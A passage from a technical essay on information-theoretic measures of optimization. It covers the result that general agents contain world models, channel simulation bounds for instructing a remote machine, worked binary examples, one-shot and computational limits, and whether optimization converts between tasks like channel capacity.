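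The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Every state is reachable from every other, there are at least two actions, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent receives a goal made up of at most n steps, or a choice between several such sequences, and acts without randomness. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices then determine p with an error of at most

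√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose p is 0.9 and the agent's chance of success is always at least half the best possible. The error is then at most 0.042 if the agent can handle goals of 201 steps, and at most 0.0042 if it can handle goals of 20,001 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a button opens a door 90% of the time. The agent must choose between two goals for 100 presses, at most k openings or more than k, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The experimenter repeats this with increasing values of k. A perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 90, which reveals that p, the probability that a press opens the door, is about 0.9. An agent that need only achieve half the best possible chance of success might switch at 89, 90 or 91, because switching anywhere else would mean choosing an option less than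 half as likely as the other. The general bound is therefore conservative in this case.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals that end after one step even though its policy places no limits on the probabilities. For example, to choose the better of two buttons, the agent only has to know which is more likely to work.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to environments the agent can only partly observe.

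The theorem resembles a converse, because it rules out high performance without information about the environment. But it doesn't measure how much agency a system has. The length of the goals and the success rate are conditions of the task, and the result is an estimate of the environment. Two agents that meet the same conditions may work in different ways, and the theorem doesn't rank them. Even a lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, since its entries would contain the same information about the environment.

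The bound also has no matching achievability result. A perfect model of the environment is enough in principle to calculate a good action for every goal, but an agent with such a model may still plan badly. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

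## Building an anchor task for a measure that lacks one

Campbell found a coding theorem for Rényi entropy by first specifying a problem and then finding which entropy was the answer. Someone who wants a coding theorem for a measure of optimization can also start with a problem and then find which measure answers it.

1. Choose who needs the number and what they will do with it. An inspector looking for hidden optimizers needs a different number from somebody preparing an agent for a goal it will learn later.
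2. Fix the resource. It can be digits, draws, queries or joules, but somebody must be able to count it without knowing the measure.
3. Say which methods are allowed. If the rules allow too little, a method outside them may do far better. If they allow too much, nobody may be able to prove a limit.
4. Find a method and calculate how much of the resource it uses.
5. Prove a converse, that no allowed method uses less.
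6. Compare the limit with the proposed measure, using an example without special symmetry. If they differ, the task supports the limit and not the measure.

### Instructing a machine

*Rate-Constrained Remote Contextual Bandits* (Pase, Gündüz and Zorzi, 2022) gives an example of a sender who knows the state of the world and a receiver who acts. The owner of some advertisements can see who is visiting a website, but a remote controller decides which advertisement each visitor gets. An engineer building the link between them needs to know how many binary digits it must carry per visitor. This example completes the first two steps.

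For the third, suppose the sender sees the state and knows how some optimizer would behave in it, while a machine receives only the sender's message. Before any state arises, the two sides share a long list of random default actions, which they can produce by running the same random-number generator from the same seed. They may use any code. In every state, the machine must take each action with the same probability as the optimizer would, but it doesn't have to take the particular action the optimizer would have taken on that occasion, so the sender can use fewer digits. Information theorists call this channel simulation, because the two sides use a perfect link to imitate a noisy one.

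In the running example, the optimizer's action matches a fair binary state 90% of the time. Sending the action itself takes one digit. Adding a biased coin to the shared list shortens the average message. In 80% of cases the coin lands on "copy", so the sender transmits the state and the machine copies it. In the other 20% the sender transmits nothing, and the machine takes the default action on the list, which matches the state half the time. The machine is then right in 80% + 10% = 90% of cases, and the average message is 0.8 digits long.

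*Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) gives a more general method. In one version, each default action on the list has an arrival time, as if actions arrived at random at a steady average rate. The sender divides each time by the ratio of the action's probability under the optimizer in the current state to its default probability, then transmits the list position of the action with the smallest result.

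In the running example, this ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for a matching action and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a mismatching one. Half of the default actions match. Dividing the matches' times by 1.8 makes them arrive 1.8 times as often, while dividing the mismatches' times by 0.2 makes them arrive a fifth as often. Matches therefore make up 0.5 × 1.8 = 90% of the adjusted arrivals, so the earliest is a match 90% of the time. Its position in the original list tends to be small, so it takes few digits to send.

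Let I be the mutual information between state and action. Li and El Gamal prove that a single case needs at most I + log₂(I + 1) + 5 digits on average. This bound is 6.15 digits for the running example, which is not useful because sending the action directly takes one digit. For a behaviour that carries 1,000 bits of information about the state, the bound is 1,015 digits, an excess of 1.5%. *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (Li, 2026) reduces this to about 1,011.

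The excess also becomes negligible if the sender handles many small cases together. A hundred cases of the running example have 53.1 bits of mutual information in total. By Li's bound for repeated cases, the sender needs at most 58.1 digits for all of them, or 0.581 per case. For a thousand cases the bound is 0.538 digits per case, and it approaches 0.531 as the number of cases grows.

The converse is that no method that imitates the optimizer correctly can average fewer than 0.531 digits per case. The two sides made their list before the state arose, so the machine learns nothing about the state from the list alone. Any information its action carries about the state must come through the message, and a message that averages L digits carries at most L bits. If the machine imitates the optimizer correctly, its actions carry 0.531 bits about the state per case, so L must be at least 0.531.

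The achievability and converse bounds meet, so mutual information is matched to this task over many cases. The limit is higher for a single case. *The Redundancy of Non-Singular Channel Simulation* (2025) proves a stronger lower bound that applies even to one use, and in the running example this bound is exactly 0.8 digits. The biased-coin method is therefore the best possible for one case.

### Optimization or distance from the default

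Suppose the optimizer wants its action to match the state, but the sender has to make the machine imitate a saboteur whose action fails to match the state 90% of the time. The sender again needs 0.531 digits per case, and would need just as many if nobody cared whether the action matched. The sender needs no digits to make the machine imitate the agent that opens a lock with a fixed combination, since both sides can put the combination on the list in advance.

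*Remote Action Generation* (Kobus and Gündüz, 2026) shows the same thing in an experiment with learning machines. A controller knows the rewards for each action and remote actors don't, although both see the state. Each actor draws a list of candidate actions from its current policy, and the controller sends the position of the one to use. The length of this message is roughly the KL divergence of the controller's policy from the actor's, plus a logarithmic term like the one in Li and El Gamal's bound. The actors also learn to imitate the controller, which brings their candidates closer to the actions it would choose. In simulated games and robot tasks, this method transmitted about a twelfth as much data as sending the actions themselves, with similar performance.

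The controller and the actors start with identical untrained policies, so the controller initially needs to send almost no bits. The number of bits rises while the controller learns faster than the actors, then falls as they catch up. An untrained controller and one that has learned the task well can therefore both send close to zero bits. If the actors instead kept choosing candidates uniformly from 16 actions, the number of bits would approach 4, the same as for naming the action directly, as the controller's policy concentrated on one action.

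Channel simulation therefore measures how far behaviour departs from a default, or how much it depends on the state if the two sides may choose the best default. To reward success, we have to change the task, for example by requiring only that the machine do at least as well as the agent by some stated goal. Doing as well as the saboteur then takes no bits, because a blind machine already matches more often than the saboteur does. The limit for this task is the rate-distortion function.

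Pase and colleagues get another limit from a stricter standard. The sender learns from experience which option is best for each kind of visitor, and the average shortfall from the best choices must approach zero. With enough visitors per round, this is possible if the link carries more than the entropy of the best option, and impossible if it carries less. One of their experiments had 16 kinds of visitor and 16 options, but one option was best for half the kinds and another for the rest, so the sender needed 1 bit per visitor instead of the 4 it takes to name any of the 16 options. The standard would also require 1 bit per case in the running example, because the machine would not be allowed to repeat the optimizer's mistakes.

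### What happens when the example loses its symmetry

The sixth step requires an asymmetric example because several different limits all equal 0.531 when the binary state is fair. Suppose instead that the state is 1 with probability 0.8, and the agent is still right 90% of the time in each state. The best blind policy now always chooses 1 and is right 80% of the time. With this policy as the default for the last three tasks in the table, these limits take different values.

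| Task | Fair state (bits) | State is 1 with probability 0.8 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Make a machine imitate the agent, mistakes included | 0.531 | 0.358 |
| Make a machine right 90% of the time | 0.531 | 0.253 |
| Match the agent's long-run record by luck | 0.531 | 0.053 |
| Tell the agent from the default | 0.737 | 0.064 |
| Match a single result by redrawing (average bits of optimization) | 0.9 | 0.290 |

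Imitating the agent now takes more information than matching its accuracy, because the agent is wrong equally often in both states even though one is four times as common. The instructions that match its accuracy with the least information make the machine right 98% of the time when the state is 1 and only 56% of the time when it is 0. Overall accuracy is still 90%, but this takes 0.253 bits instead of the 0.358 needed to imitate the agent.

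Matching 90% of the time by luck is far easier here because the default is right 80% of the time. The KL divergence between a 90/10 coin and an 80/20 one is 0.053 bits, and the policy that always chooses 1 gets at least 90 matches in 100 cases about once in 175 attempts. With a fair state, a blind policy would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ attempts. Bits of optimization fall to 0.290 because a match is now worth only 0.322 bits.

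The number of bits needed to imitate the agent also depends on what the shared list may contain. The agent chooses 1 in 74% of cases, and imitation takes 0.358 bits if the list has the same proportion of 1s. If the machine can only draw candidates from a fair coin, imitation takes 0.531 bits, and the difference is the KL divergence between a 74% coin and a fair one. If the list contains only 1s, no message can make the machine choose 0, so imitation is impossible. A default policy can therefore get results very close to the agent's even when no number of bits would let it imitate the agent's actions.

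Someone who had looked only at the fair state could take any of these numbers to be "the amount of optimization". A link with a capacity of 0.290 bits per case would be more than enough to make the machine right 90% of the time, but not enough to make it behave like the agent.

### Acting once

Coding theorems mostly concern averages over many uses, but an agent may get only one chance, and its action may be irreversible. The many uses can, however, happen at the same time. Pase and colleagues average the shortfall over many rounds, but they count digits per visitor by averaging over the visitors within a single round. An operator with thousands of copies of a program can likewise apply the per-case limit on imitation even if each copy acts only once, provided the copies face independent cases. A thousand copies facing the same state are closer to a single case.

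For a single agent, we need a theory that doesn't rely on long blocks. *One-Shot Coding and Applications* (2025) describes this one-shot setting as the most fundamental in information theory, because it assumes nothing about the length of the signal or the structure of the channel. The 0.8 digits for one case of the running example is a one-shot result, but it is still an average over states and coin tosses. On any one occasion, the sender transmits one digit or none, and the machine may be wrong.

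A guarantee for a single use has to limit the chance of failure. *Channel Simulation* (Cao, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) fixes the number of possible messages and requires the machine's action probabilities to stay within a tolerance ε of the correct ones in every state. It proves a single-use lower bound on the number of messages and shows that methods with shared randomness come close to that bound.

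For one case of the running example, the bound requires two possible messages unless ε is at least 0.4. At that tolerance, the machine can toss a coin and needs no message. For ten cases with no error, the bound requires at least 358 possible messages, compared with 1,024 for naming every action. For a thousand cases with a tolerance of 1%, a fixed-length message needs about 600 digits. This is more than the 538 that suffice on average when message lengths can vary, because a fixed-length message has to allow for unusual runs of cases.

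But the limit now depends on ε, so no single number describes the task. Shannon's source coding theorem avoids this problem only because the effect of the tolerance becomes negligible over long strings. A measure for irreversible acts would have to be a curve showing how much of the resource is needed for each tolerated chance of failure. The limit on random search with a fixed number of draws is a simple example.

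### Proving limits on computation

The limits on instructing a machine all leave out the work of finding the right message, which may require the sender to search a very long list. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) describes a theorem about every method that examines random default actions in turn and selects one. On average, such a method must examine at least as many actions as the largest ratio of an action's probability under the optimizer to its probability under the default. That ratio is at least 2 to the power of the mutual information.

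One case of the running example requires an average of 1.8 actions. Handling twenty cases together requires 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000, strings of actions, and handling a hundred requires about 3 × 10²⁵. The sender therefore can't get close to 0.531 digits per case this way. The biased coin uses 0.8 digits per case but needs no search.

This is a true converse about computing effort, but it covers only methods that select from a list. If the task has enough structure, another method can be exponentially faster. Suppose a machine has to go to a target position on a line, with an error spread evenly over one metre. The sender and the machine share a random offset of up to half a metre in either direction. The sender adds the offset to the target position, rounds to the nearest metre and sends the result. The machine subtracts the offset. Flamich and Gündüz explain that the machine's error then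 has exactly the required distribution. The calculation takes one addition, one rounding and one subtraction, however many bits the position carries.

A converse for all algorithms would have to rule out every shortcut like this one, which is rarely possible today. For example, nobody has proved that there is no fast general method for satisfying logical formulas, which is the question of whether P equals NP. A theorem that finding a 300-bit solution takes at least a certain amount of computing would therefore usually depend on an unproved assumption.

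One way around the difficulty is to restrict what an algorithm can observe, as oracle complexity does, and count its observations instead of its computing steps. Another is to accept a theorem that rests on an unproven assumption, as cryptographers routinely do when they prove that breaking a cipher is at least as hard as a problem that no one has solved efficiently despite decades of attempts. A measure of optimization could have a similar converse, which would be as reliable as the assumption behind it.

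### Converting between tasks

A measure with a coding theorem for one task may be of little use for another. Wentworth has pointed out that channel capacity, by contrast, is fungible, like money or energy. Shannon showed that any line can carry speech or telegrams, given a suitable encoder and decoder. Capacity alone determines how much gets through over long messages.

Cao and colleagues discuss a known theorem that one noisy channel can imitate another at a rate equal to the ratio of their capacities. A line that flips 10% of its digits has a capacity of 0.531 bits per use, and one that flips 25% has 0.189, so each use of the better line is worth 2.8 uses of the worse one. Cao and colleagues also show that the exchange is lossy in finite blocks. If we turn a thousand uses of the 10% line into reliable digits and use these to imitate the same line, with a tolerance of 1% at each step, we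 get back roughly three quarters of the uses. With a million uses, we get back over 99%.

No theorem like this exists for optimization. A program that achieves 20 bits by opening locks cannot convert them into 20 bits of good chess. Even within random search, the bits don't combine simply. Finding two separate 10-bit targets takes far fewer draws than finding one 20-bit target, as in the earlier example of the lock with two clicking halves.

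Information about the world doesn't convert into optimization at a fixed rate either. In Wentworth's password example, observing 50 bits released a million bits of optimization. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* concludes that bits of knowledge can become bits of optimization only if the world is already set up to allow it. It calls for a definition of "natural" laws and raises the question of whether anything like a lock could arise spontaneously under them. If locks could be ruled out in some class of worlds, a fixed rate might hold there.

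Conversion is easiest when the tasks already yield the same resource, such as money. A gambler can bet baseball winnings on horse races, so a doubling of capital has the same value whichever tip produced it. Reductions in computer science are more general because they translate one problem into another. A program that solves logical formulas can also solve timetabling and packing problems once somebody has translated them into formulas. But the translated problem may be much larger than the original, and the increase varies between problems, so there is no fixed exchange rate. To show that optimization is fungible in the way capacity is, somebody would have to specify a family of tasks and a method of translating between them, and prove that the loss per task approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.
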